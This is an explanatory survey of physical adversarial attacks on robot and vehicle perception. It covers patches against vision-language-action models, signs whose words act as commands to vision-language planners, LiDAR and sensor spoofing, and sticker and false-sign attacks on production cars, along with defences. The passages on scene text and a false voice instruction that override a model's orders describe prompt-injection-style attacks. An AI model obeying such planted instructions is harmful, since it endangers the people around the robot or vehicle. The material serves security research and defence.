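The attacker chooses the target action. Besides making the arm freeze, which is the usual safe state for a factory arm, the printed patches made it move forward when it should not have. In simulation, OpenVLA carried out the attacker's chosen action in 82% of its steps under the white-box attack and 67% under the black-box attack, compared with 25% without a patch.

An attack can also use a solid object. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) covered a ball of 3 cm radius with a texture they calculated using only the outputs of two vision-language-action models, π0 and RDT. On a real two-armed Aloha robot, the ball reduced average success over five tasks from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. They call the ball universal because the same texture is meant to work across tasks and models. In simulation, the effect fell by about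 half or more when only one of the robot's three cameras could see the ball.

The experiment did not include a plain ball as a control. A plain ball might also lower the robot's success, because it is unfamiliar and may be in the gripper's way. The simulated results support this concern, since ordinary changes to the scene did about as much damage as the attack. On a tidy table, the ball with the calculated pattern reduced π0's success from 75.1% to 36.4%. Random lighting, different materials and irrelevant objects reduced it to 35.4% without an attack. Adding the ball to these changes reduced success to 1.9%.

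There are few other black-box results on real robot arms. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes three physical tasks, each repeated three times, in which the robot failed every time with a patch in view. When Han and colleagues tested the same method on π0-FAST in simulation, the robot failed in 26.0% of runs, only slightly more than the 20.8% with a clean patch. They were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors would have. The patch may also work poorly on a model built differently from the one the attacker used to prepare it.

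Patches seem to transfer more easily between closely related models. Han and colleagues prepared some of their patches on a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tested them on versions that developers had adapted to the simulated tasks. The white-box patches still caused failure in every run, and the black-box patches in 79.3% of runs. This is a concern for any robot whose developer started from a public model, because an attacker can download the same model.

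Making a robot do a different task is much harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested a patch meant to make a small robot arm pick up a watch when it had been told to pick up a toy bee. The patch worked in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a simpler attack, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test on other variants of a model called InstructVLA, patches of this kind worked in at most 12% of trials. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes an attack that falls between these two goals, using a patch meant to disrupt the robot's handling of one object chosen by the attacker. The attack was found to be effective in tests on five robot policies, and it could carry over to targets whose internal workings the attacker cannot see.

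Researchers only partly understand how a patch affects a VLA internally. Wang and colleagues found that the model's attention for words such as "bowl" moved from the bowl to the background or to areas beside the patch. In the first frame with the patch, the direction of movement usually changed by 30 to 60 degrees. They caution that attention is only a proxy for what the model links to a word and doesn't prove what caused the error. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compared the features that a VLA extracts from an image with and without a patch, and found that one well-known attack had an effect similar to adding another robot to the scene, which the paper calls a "phantom robot". If that is right, the arm may move wrongly because the model misjudges the arm's position, even though the attacker optimised the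 patch only to change the arm's movements.

### Written words that act as commands

Some drones and experimental cars use a vision-language model as a planner. The model receives camera images and a written prompt, and outputs a decision such as "brake", which conventional software carries out. It can read text in the images, and it processes the words on a sign together with the operator's prompt. It has no reliable way to distinguish the operator's instructions from text in the scene.

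In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploited this with signs that anyone can read. The attack is black-box, but it assumes the attacker knows the robot's task and the text of its prompt. Another language model proposes short phrases and uses the target's answers to find which ones work. A search then finds the combination of phrase and colours that works best across many images. Not every sign works. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, the planner still chose to stop when a sign read "Proceed", but chose to go when the same word appeared in different colours.

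The tests used two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, so the attacks may succeed more or less often on current models. In the landing test, a drone has to choose the empty roof out of two, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one. In the tracking test, a drone looks for a police car, and the attacker labels a civilian car as a police car. In the driving test, the attacker uses a sign to try to change what a car does near pedestrians or other vehicles. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images that the search had not used.

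| Test | Source of images | GPT-4o without sign | GPT-4o with sign | InternVL without sign | InternVL with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | Simulator | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone tracking | Simulator | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | Recorded street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Car's own camera | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
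| Small car, sign at the side | Car's own camera | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The signs worked better on GPT-4o than on InternVL, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. Without any sign, InternVL made more mistakes than GPT-4o, and in the driving test the sign raised InternVL's error rate by only about 18 percentage points.

Most of these tests involved a decision about a still image, but in a further test a simulated drone flew the whole approach. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When a roof covered in debris had a sign reading "Safe to land", the drone went there in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing.

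Only the tests with the small car used printed signs and a physical vehicle. The researchers parked another small vehicle in its path, so the right decision was to stop, and varied the lighting and the sign's position. They scored the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, so the percentages are rates of wrong commands, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned a possible collision but then described the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward".

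The researchers removed the sign in the condition without an attack, so the experiment can't show what an irrelevant sign would have done. Tests on the simulated images give a partial answer. Signs with poorly chosen words but optimised colours worked on GPT-4o in 6.3% of landing images and none of the tracking images. Signs with well-chosen words in plain black and white worked in 25.5% of landing images and 86.5% of tracking images. The meaning of the words therefore accounts for most of the effect in tracking, while landing also depends heavily on the colours.

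In the experiments, optimising a sign over many images also made it work more often on new ones. A sign designed for a single landing image worked in 84% of tests on that image but only 48% on new ones, while a sign designed for many images worked in 73% of tests on those images and 71% on new ones.

An ordinary adversarial patch did much worse in the landing test, even as a white-box attack on LLaVA, another vision-language model. A patch covering 5.5% of the image worked in 10% of tests, and one covering 64% worked in 40%. Burbano and colleagues suggest that a meaningless pattern is less able to push a model towards a particular answer when the model writes out its reasoning, but a sign with words can influence that reasoning.

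A fake detour sign would send many drivers the wrong way, but a driver would not steer into pedestrians to obey a piece of cardboard with "turn left" written on it, as the planner chose to do in one of the tests. Making the model ignore all text would be a poor remedy, because cars have to follow the signs that workers hold up at roadworks. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation, which is harder than detecting that a sign contains text.

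### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

Patterns can also mislead a robot about distance. Many robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them, a quantity called disparity. The nearer the object, the larger the disparity $d$, and the distance is

$$Z = \frac{f B}{d}$$

where $B$ is the spacing between the lenses and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With lenses 0.3 m apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the back of a van 15 metres ahead has a disparity of 20 pixels.

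Now suppose the van has vertical stripes that repeat every 15 cm, which is 10 pixels at that distance. Every stripe looks like its neighbours, so the software finds good matches at disparities of 10, 20 and 30 pixels, which correspond to distances of 30, 15 and 10 metres. If it selects 30 pixels, the van seems 5 metres closer than it is, and the robot may brake for no reason. If it selects 10 pixels, the van seems twice as far away as it is, and the robot may brake too late.

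The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, hand-written algorithms and learned models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Even a small pattern can be enough if it is in the right place. The university's announcement gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often this would happen on a road.

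*DepthVanish* (2025) found that a physical patch made by simply repeating a calculated texture worked poorly against learned stereo models. Adding regular gaps between the repetitions, which produces stripes, made the patch much more effective.

The weakness comes from the matching problem, so it affects both hand-written software and learned models, and a learned stereo model would be a poor backup for a hand-written one. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can produce the same ambiguity without an attacker.

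## How can lasers, sound or radio signals deceive a robot's sensors?

Sensor spoofing uses light, sound or radio waves to make a sensor's measurements wrong before the software receives them. This differs from a printed patch, which the camera records correctly but the software then processes wrongly. Much of the research concerns LiDAR, which almost all driverless taxis use.

### How false light changes a distance

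A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and measures the time $t$ until the reflection returns. Light travels at a speed $c$ of about 300,000 km per second and covers the distance twice, so

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A lidar's laser pulse returns from a pedestrian 30 metres away after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm. The sensor repeats the measurement in thousands of directions. The resulting points, called a point cloud, outline the surfaces around it.

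A basic LiDAR can't distinguish its own reflected pulses from an attacker's pulses of the same wavelength. It usually treats the strongest pulse as the reflection, and a laser aimed straight at the sensor is easily stronger than light scattered back from a surface such as a coat. If the attacker's pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, the LiDAR records a surface 15 metres away, whatever is there. An attacker who knows when the LiDAR measures each direction can time many pulses so that the false points form the back of a car.

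Hiding an object takes less precision than faking one, because the false points don't need to form a shape. The attacker sends pulses so rapidly that at least one falls within nearly every measurement. The points that should lie on a pedestrian then scatter to random distances, so the detector misses the pedestrian.

Attackers' control over the point cloud has grown quickly. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attack in 2017 could add about 10 points and later ones about 200. A car close ahead produces about 2,000, so an attacker with only 200 had to find a pattern that exploited a weakness in the detector. Sato and colleagues added more than 6,000 points, enough to copy a whole car.

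A mirror can also mislead a LiDAR by reflecting the laser pulse in another direction. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested this with one family of spinning LiDARs, in dry weather and at low speed.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

In earlier physical tests, the LiDAR stood still or approached at no more than 5 km/h, and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. A car on the road is harder to attack because the attacker has to keep the laser on a small, fast-moving sensor, and at 100 metres a slight aiming error can make the beam miss by metres.

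In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) attacked a car's LiDAR with a device that finds and follows the sensor automatically. On a closed private road, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack began from about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian every time between 70 and 30 metres and 96% of the time between 30 and 20 metres. Without an attack, it always found the pedestrian between 40 and 10 metres.

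A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus another 8 if it takes half a second to react, so it can't stop in time if it first detects the pedestrian at 20 metres. Fooling the detector completely seems to require removing at least 95% of the pedestrian's points. But between 20 and 10 metres, the attack at 60 km/h removed 93% of the points, and the detector still missed the pedestrian 85% of the time.

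Because a person was driving, this test couldn't show how an automated car would react. The researchers therefore ran slower tests with a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program. It normally stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car, but under attack, at up to 5 km/h, it drove into the mock car. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that existed only in the point cloud and remained stopped throughout the attack. The researchers give no success rate for these tests.

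The attack depends on a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, because the device turns only sideways. Adding the false wall also required a LiDAR that fires in a predictable pattern, as older models do.

### Randomised timing and pulse fingerprints

Newer LiDARs have features that stop sensors on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, and these also make spoofing harder.

Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will leave. One LiDAR in the 2023 study varies the interval by up to 0.3 microseconds. By the distance formula, a false point can then land up to 45 metres from where the attacker wanted it.

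Pulse fingerprinting marks a LiDAR's own light. The sensor appears to send two pulses with a particular time gap between them and to reject reflections that lack this gap.

Sato and colleagues measured both features on real sensors, then simulated how the altered point clouds would affect several detectors. Timing randomisation cut the success rate for adding a car from 80–100% to 16–34%, depending on the detector. It reduced the success of hiding a car by only 35% on average, because hiding doesn't depend on exact timing. Fingerprinting reduced the success of hiding by 63%, but of adding by just 3%. About a hundred false points still matched the gap by chance and got through, and many detectors will report a car from that few.

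The difference was clearer in a driving simulator, where a car approached a hidden vehicle at 40 km/h. When the attack started 20 metres away, the car crashed in all 10 runs with a randomised LiDAR and in none with a fingerprinting one.

The 2025 study then found a way to weaken fingerprinting. An attacker who knows roughly when the LiDAR scans the target can concentrate the pulses in those moments, which makes accidental matches much more common. In stationary tests, this removed at least 96% of the points in the attacked area on two LiDARs with fingerprinting. The table compares the results of the road tests at 60 km/h with the share of pedestrians the detector missed without an attack.

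| Distance to pedestrian | Randomised LiDAR: no attack | Randomised LiDAR: attack | Fingerprinting LiDAR: no attack | Fingerprinting LiDAR: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

On the fingerprinting LiDAR, the attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres. At shorter distances, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so the 50% figure is not evidence that the attack had an effect. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their device often failing to detect the LiDAR's laser, which it needs for timing.

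A fingerprint with more pulses would be harder to match, but eye safety limits the total laser power. If a LiDAR divides its power among $N$ pulses, its range falls by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$. Using four pulses instead of one would cut a range of 200 metres to about 100.

Another defence tries to recover the real reflections, which still reach the sensor during an attack. Most LiDARs record only the strongest peak in the returning signal, but *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the full signal. The LiDAR fires 96 beams at once. The attacker's broad beam produces the same pulses in all 96 receivers, while the real reflections differ because each beam hits a different spot. A neural network trained on simulated attacks learned to separate them. Under a real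 attack, it recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in stationary scenes and 73% in driving scenes at up to about 30 km/h. Both figures are large improvements on almost none, but few commercial LiDARs provide the full signal.

### Losing track of position

Robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In scan matching, software shifts and rotates the latest point cloud until it fits a map or an earlier scan:

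$$\min_{R,\,s}\; \sum_i \big\lVert R\,p_i + s - q_i \big\rVert^2$$

Here $p_i$ is a point in the new scan, $q_i$ is the nearest point on the map, $R$ is a rotation and $s$ is a shift. In a long corridor with smooth walls, the walls fix the robot's sideways position, but sliding the scan along the corridor hardly changes the sum. If a single pillar fixes the robot's position along the corridor, hiding that pillar can make the robot lose track of where it is.

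In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) looked for such weak spots along a known route and attacked a ground robot there. Hiding LiDAR points shifted the robot's estimated position by 4.2 to 8.4 metres, depending on the algorithm, and adding points shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 metres. On a local road, 0.29 metres is enough to put a car on the lane line. The conditions favoured the attacker because the robot used only LiDAR to find its position and the researchers had limited the sensor's range to 50 metres. In simulated places with features on all sides, the errors mostly stayed below 0.4 metres.

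*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes their next attack, which also works in such places. It adds a false wall that keeps moving, so the software matches it wrongly in scan after scan. In simulations based on recorded drives, 87.2% of attacks with the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 metres, compared with 22.8% with a stationary wall. In a real indoor test, the figure was close to 100%, even for two algorithms that combine LiDAR with motion sensors. But this figure comes from processing each recording 100 times with different random settings, so it is weak evidence of how often a new attack would work. The researchers also used an older LiDAR and expect newer ones with timing randomisation to resist the attack better.

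One defence compares the movement estimated from LiDAR with the movement measured by inertial sensors, which detect acceleration and rotation. If the two disagree, the robot ignores the LiDAR and relies on its inertial sensors. In simulation, this method detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It only works against short attacks, because the position error from inertial sensors grows quickly. A constant acceleration error $a$ causes a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2$ after $\tau$ seconds, so an error of 0.05 m/s² puts the position off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds.

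Attackers can also target the sensors used for such a check. Many inertial sensors contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at the right pitch can make it vibrate, so the sensor registers movement while the robot stands still. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals, and a stronger fake signal with altered timing can give it a false position. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) lists this among the attacks that can cause severe navigation errors, and also describes radio signals that manipulate radar. Comparing several sensors still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to produce the same false movement in all of them.

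### Attacks on a robot arm's camera and microphone

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight black-box sensor attacks on four vision-language-action models (VLAs). Six targeted cameras, using lasers, projected images, electromagnetic interference with the camera's data, and ultrasound. The ultrasound acts on the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, which then corrects for shaking that isn't happening and blurs the picture. The other two attacks sent inaudible signals into a microphone, either to drown out the user's instruction or to add a false one.

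The researchers first recorded how each attack affects a real sensor, then reproduced those effects in the LIBERO simulator. Afterwards they attacked a real Franka arm that had to pick up and place a block. The table shows how often two of the models completed their tasks. The simulation figures are averages over four sets of tasks, with the camera attacks at their strongest setting.

| Attack | OpenVLA, simulated | OpenVLA, real arm | π0, simulated | π0, real arm |
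|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 5 of 10 | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Blinding laser | 0% | 0 of 10 | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 39% | 0 of 10 | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 0 of 10 | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| False voice instruction | 47% | 3 of 10 | 78% | 9 of 10 |

The real arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, grasped the wrong thing or moved erratically. Lu and colleagues conclude that the physical results agree well with the simulation, but for π0 the camera attacks did far more damage on the real arm. A projected image hardly affected π0 in simulation, but on the real arm it cut π0's successes from ten out of ten to one. One possible reason is that the models had trained on only an hour of recordings from the real setup. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten trials of a single task, but that drop is too large to be chance.

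The false voice instruction told the robot to ignore its orders and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT, a newer version of OpenVLA, was the most vulnerable because it has an extra module that makes it follow instructions more closely, which also improves its normal performance. Its success rate in simulation fell from 97% to 2%.

As a defence, the researchers used adversarial training, in which about 30% of the training data contained one of the six camera attacks. In simulation, OpenVLA's success rate without an attack fell from 77% to 74%. Under medium ultrasound blur it rose from practically zero to 44%, but under a medium projected image it rose only from 42% to 45%. The tests used the same kinds of attack as the training, so they don't show whether the defence would help against a new one. The researchers didn't try the defence on the real arm.

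### How much of the failure belongs to AI?

The first step in these attacks is physical. A LiDAR that receives a false pulse measures a false distance, whether the software that uses the measurement is learned or hand-written. The Autoware vehicle that hit the mock car used a hand-written rule, not a learned detector, to group neighbouring points into objects. Scan matching also uses conventional geometry, so SLAMSpoof can mislead a robot with no learned components.

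When a learned component interprets the sensor data, its training strongly affects whether false signals deceive it. In the 2023 study, Sato and colleagues trained one detector design on different data sets and gave each version false points scattered by timing randomisation. The version trained on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, reported a car every time, while the version trained by Baidu's Apollo driving project reported one in 10% of cases.

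That doesn't make the Apollo version safer overall. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which is useful when a real car is mostly hidden behind a van. This sensitivity made it easy to deceive with false points but hard to deceive by removing real ones, whereas the Apollo version was easier to deceive by removing points. Developers can shift the balance between these errors by choosing different training data, but they can't restore information that the sensor has lost. For example, if a laser saturates every pixel that showed a cup, more training won't help a robot arm locate it.

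### Can several sensors protect one another?

The usual remedy is sensor fusion, which combines data from different kinds of sensor. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares the detectors' lists of objects. How well this protects the vehicle depends on what the software does when the lists differ.

| The vehicle reports an object if | To add a false object, an attacker must deceive | To hide a real object, an attacker must deceive |
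|---|---|---|
| both of two sensors detect it | both | one |
| either of two sensors detects it | one | both |
| at least two of three sensors detect it | two | two |

For a pedestrian, the "either" rule is safer, but it lets anyone who can deceive one sensor make the car brake for nothing.

In early fusion, the software combines the sensor data before looking for objects. For example, it may attach to each LiDAR point the image features from the same place in the camera picture. One network then processes the combined data. It learns during training how much weight to give each sensor, so there is no explicit rule for disagreements. If the LiDAR was nearly always right in the training data, the network may rely on it even when the camera shows an empty road.

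Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, and only a small number targeted sensor fusion. One attack on fusion, the frustum attack, works because a single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. Without touching the camera, an attacker places false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, along the same line of sight. These points create an object that seems to match the camera image but is at the wrong distance.

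Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attack on a camera and LiDAR together. They inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into 400 recorded street scenes, along with LiDAR points at the matching position. The detector reported the false object in 85.5% of the scenes. The experiment altered data files and used no lasers. A real attacker would have to estimate the relative positions of the camera and LiDAR, deliver both signals within about a tenth of a second, and keep them aligned as the car moved. It's also unclear how much the picture contributed. The detector reported 88% of the false cars, but in the 2023 study the same detector design reported a false car in 88% to 100% of cases from LiDAR points alone, when timing randomisation didn't disturb them.

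A physical object avoids the synchronisation problem. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated a shape that detectors for both sensors tend to miss, then 3D-printed it and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR. One object can make both sensors fail because they measure the same surface. Adding radar may not solve this, since Khan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which objects interfered with all three sensors at once.

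## Do perception attacks work on vehicles in service, and what stops them?

Most of the attacks described so far succeeded against software that researchers had chosen and could run as often as they liked. A production car is harder to attack because its manufacturer keeps the model secret, so an attacker has to design a pattern using a public model and hope that it also fools the car's. The car's cameras also capture the pattern from many distances as the car approaches, and one correct detection may be enough to defeat the attack.

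### Hiding signs from four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years against three published methods for hiding traffic signs with stickers (RP₂, SIB and FTE). They don't say which four cars they used, but all are among these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. For each method, they designed the stickers using two public detectors, without access to the cars' software. They then drove each car past a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign on a car park roof, three times per combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

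| Car | Signs it recognises | Remembers a sign it no longer sees | Sticker combinations that hid a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop, speed limit | Yes | 2 of 12 |
| 3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run, and the other two hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of how well the stickers transferred between research models. Those tests were also a poor guide to which attack would work on the cars. RP₂ had transferred in only 18.9% of cases, but one version of it hid the sign from car 2 every time, while FTE had transferred in 89.8% of cases and failed on every car.

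Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, because an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight. But such attacks would not fail every run in 28 combinations, so the low overall rate is not due to chance. Nobody had released code for the three methods, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. Their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the original targets. They also estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This is less convincing, because it counts all the sales of five brands, and they tested one model each from four of them.

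### One glimpse is enough

To explain the failures, the researchers tested how the cars behave after detecting a sign. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still reacted to the missing sign every time. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

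With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. A false sign has to succeed only once. If $h_j$ is the chance that the sign stays hidden at moment $j$, $a_j$ is the chance that a false sign fools the car at that moment, and the moments are independent, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

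Suppose there are 20 such moments. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each one has a $0.9^{20}$ chance of hiding it throughout the approach, or about 12%. A false sign that fools the system with 10% probability at each moment has a $1 - 0.9^{20}$ chance of fooling it at least once, or about 88%.

Successive images are not independent. A sticker that works at 12 metres probably also works at 11.9 metres, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. If the result were the same at all 20 moments, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. On a real approach, the images are somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent. Wang and colleagues therefore group the images into stretches of road, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. They know only that one second is enough, so they average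 over values from 0.05 seconds to one second.

Success also varies with distance, and the distance at which an attack works worst limits its overall success. In a white-box test on a research detector, RP₂ hid a stop sign in 57% of images on average, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. When the researchers' formula accounts for memory, RP₂'s success rate drops to 6.6%. The same adjustment lowers SIB's rate from 87% to 45% and FTE's from 48% to 5%. For black-box attacks on six other research detectors, it lowers the average from 39% to 13%, which is much closer to the results on the cars.

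Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Car 1 had no memory and still resisted every attack, while the only car the stickers fooled did have memory. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones the researchers used to prepare the stickers. Car 2's weakness is also unexplained. Its manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, which would make it miss more signs.

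The slow test speed probably also helped the cars resist the attack. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 mph, and just over two seconds at 30 mph. If memorising a sign takes one second and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding it in each second, the formula gives the attack a success rate of 24% at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. Safety rules for the car park prevented a faster test.

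Even a successful attack on perception may not change what a vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on a complete driving system, because tracking, planning and control made up for the misses. Many experiments don't test a complete driving system. For *The Outline of Deception* (2025), researchers photographed altered signs printed on A4 paper, in one example from half a metre away. Tests on whole vehicles mostly use simulators or model cars. The attack in *Beyond Crash* (2026) is meant to lead a car along a route the attacker chooses, but the physical test used a small model car following another vehicle with a phone screen on its back. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studies pedestrians in patterned T-shirts who try to stop a car together.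 It relies on simulation because a real test would be expensive and could endanger the pedestrians.

### False signs and the tests on Teslas

Attacks that make a false sign appear should succeed much more often than attacks that hide a real one, according to the same formulas. SIB can do both, and its estimated black-box success rate is 64% for making a stop sign appear and 12% for hiding one. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars, but two of these researchers later took part in a study that did.

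*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box attack, meaning one that needs no access to the target system's internals. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or a logo but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. Only 21% of the people they surveyed saw a real sign in the pictures. They then drove cars from two leading brands past the pictures ten times in each arrangement, clearing the car's memory after every run. In 97% of the runs, the cars displayed a nonexistent 5 km/h speed limit or "children crossing" warning.

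The 97% covers only what appeared on the dashboard, not sudden braking. The researchers studied braking in a simulator, where a car controlled by a complete driving program stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older false signs, including SIB's, because the detector recognised them only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. One detection may be enough to display a symbol on the dashboard, but this driving program needed the sign to be detected for longer before it stopped the car.

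Earlier tests on Teslas show a similar difference between adding and removing things. In 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* described how stickers on the road made a Model S steer into the oncoming lane. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the lane recognition handled broken or partly covered markings well, but three inconspicuous stickers created a false marking. Software that can follow a damaged line has to accept weak evidence that a line exists, which an attacker can easily supply.

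Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because a driver should always be ready to take over by steering or braking. That answer is reasonable for a car with an attentive driver, but it doesn't apply to a driverless taxi.

In 2020, another group of researchers hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a digital screen for half a second, and a Tesla using Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They also made the car brake by projecting an image of a pedestrian onto the road. Tesla has replaced much of the software since then.

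More recent evidence on Teslas is indirect. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, filmed a car with flashing emergency lights through the front camera of a 2023 Model 3 and ran four public detectors on the video. The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but repeatedly fell below 0.4 for three of them with the lights on. Adding an object tracker did not solve the problem. The experiment shows that images from a Tesla's camera can confuse public detectors, but the researchers had no access to Tesla's own detector, so it does not show that the Tesla would have missed the car. An attacker could buy such lights online, as the researchers did.

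### What people do to robotaxis

Documented interference with driverless cars has so far been much cruder. In the summer of 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel protested against robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of empty ones. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reports dozens of cases in a few months, and each car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. While California was deciding whether to let the robotaxi companies expand, Fortune (2023) reported that the group had published instructions in a video that spread on TikTok.

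Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of 'trapping' Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, explains that the software treats the cone as roadworks that it must not pass. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, called the protest vandalism and said the protesters' account of how its cars work was incorrect, in a statement quoted by Stumpf (2023) in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. If Cuthbertson's explanation is right, the trick involves no perception error. The car correctly detects a cone and stops, which is normally the safe thing to do, so anyone who can trigger that stop can take the car out of service.

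Traffic cones can still stop a robotaxi. In Denver, where Waymo launched its service in September 2026, police believe that one man has thrown eggs at its cars about 30 times after blocking them with cones and a Toyota Corolla. Waymo puts the cost of cleaning at $800 to $2,000 per car, according to Cuthbertson. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the district attorney's office did not believe a crime had occurred, because there was no damage. In Los Angeles, police arrested a man who had climbed onto a Waymo at a busy junction and torn out components, according to International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*.

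The closest thing to an adversarial patch in public use targeted surveillance cameras that watch traffic, not a vehicle's own perception. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) reports on a car wrap that stopped Flock's cameras from recognising a Toyota as a car.

### Why is there no known crash?

Nobody has publicly attributed a road crash to an adversarial attack. This is partly because the attacks are difficult, at least when the aim is to hide a sign. Difficulty is less of an explanation for false signs, which Ma and colleagues used to fool two production cars almost every time.

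The attacker's motive and the effort required probably matter more. Someone who wants cars to ignore a stop sign can remove it, which also affects human drivers, and someone who wants to stop a robotaxi needs only a traffic cone. An adversarial pattern is worth the effort mainly to an attacker who wants the cause to go unnoticed.

A successful attack would also rarely end in a crash. A car that misses a stop sign hits something only if another vehicle is crossing at that moment, neither driver reacts, and the car's detector also overlooks the other vehicle. A false stop sign is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is following too closely.

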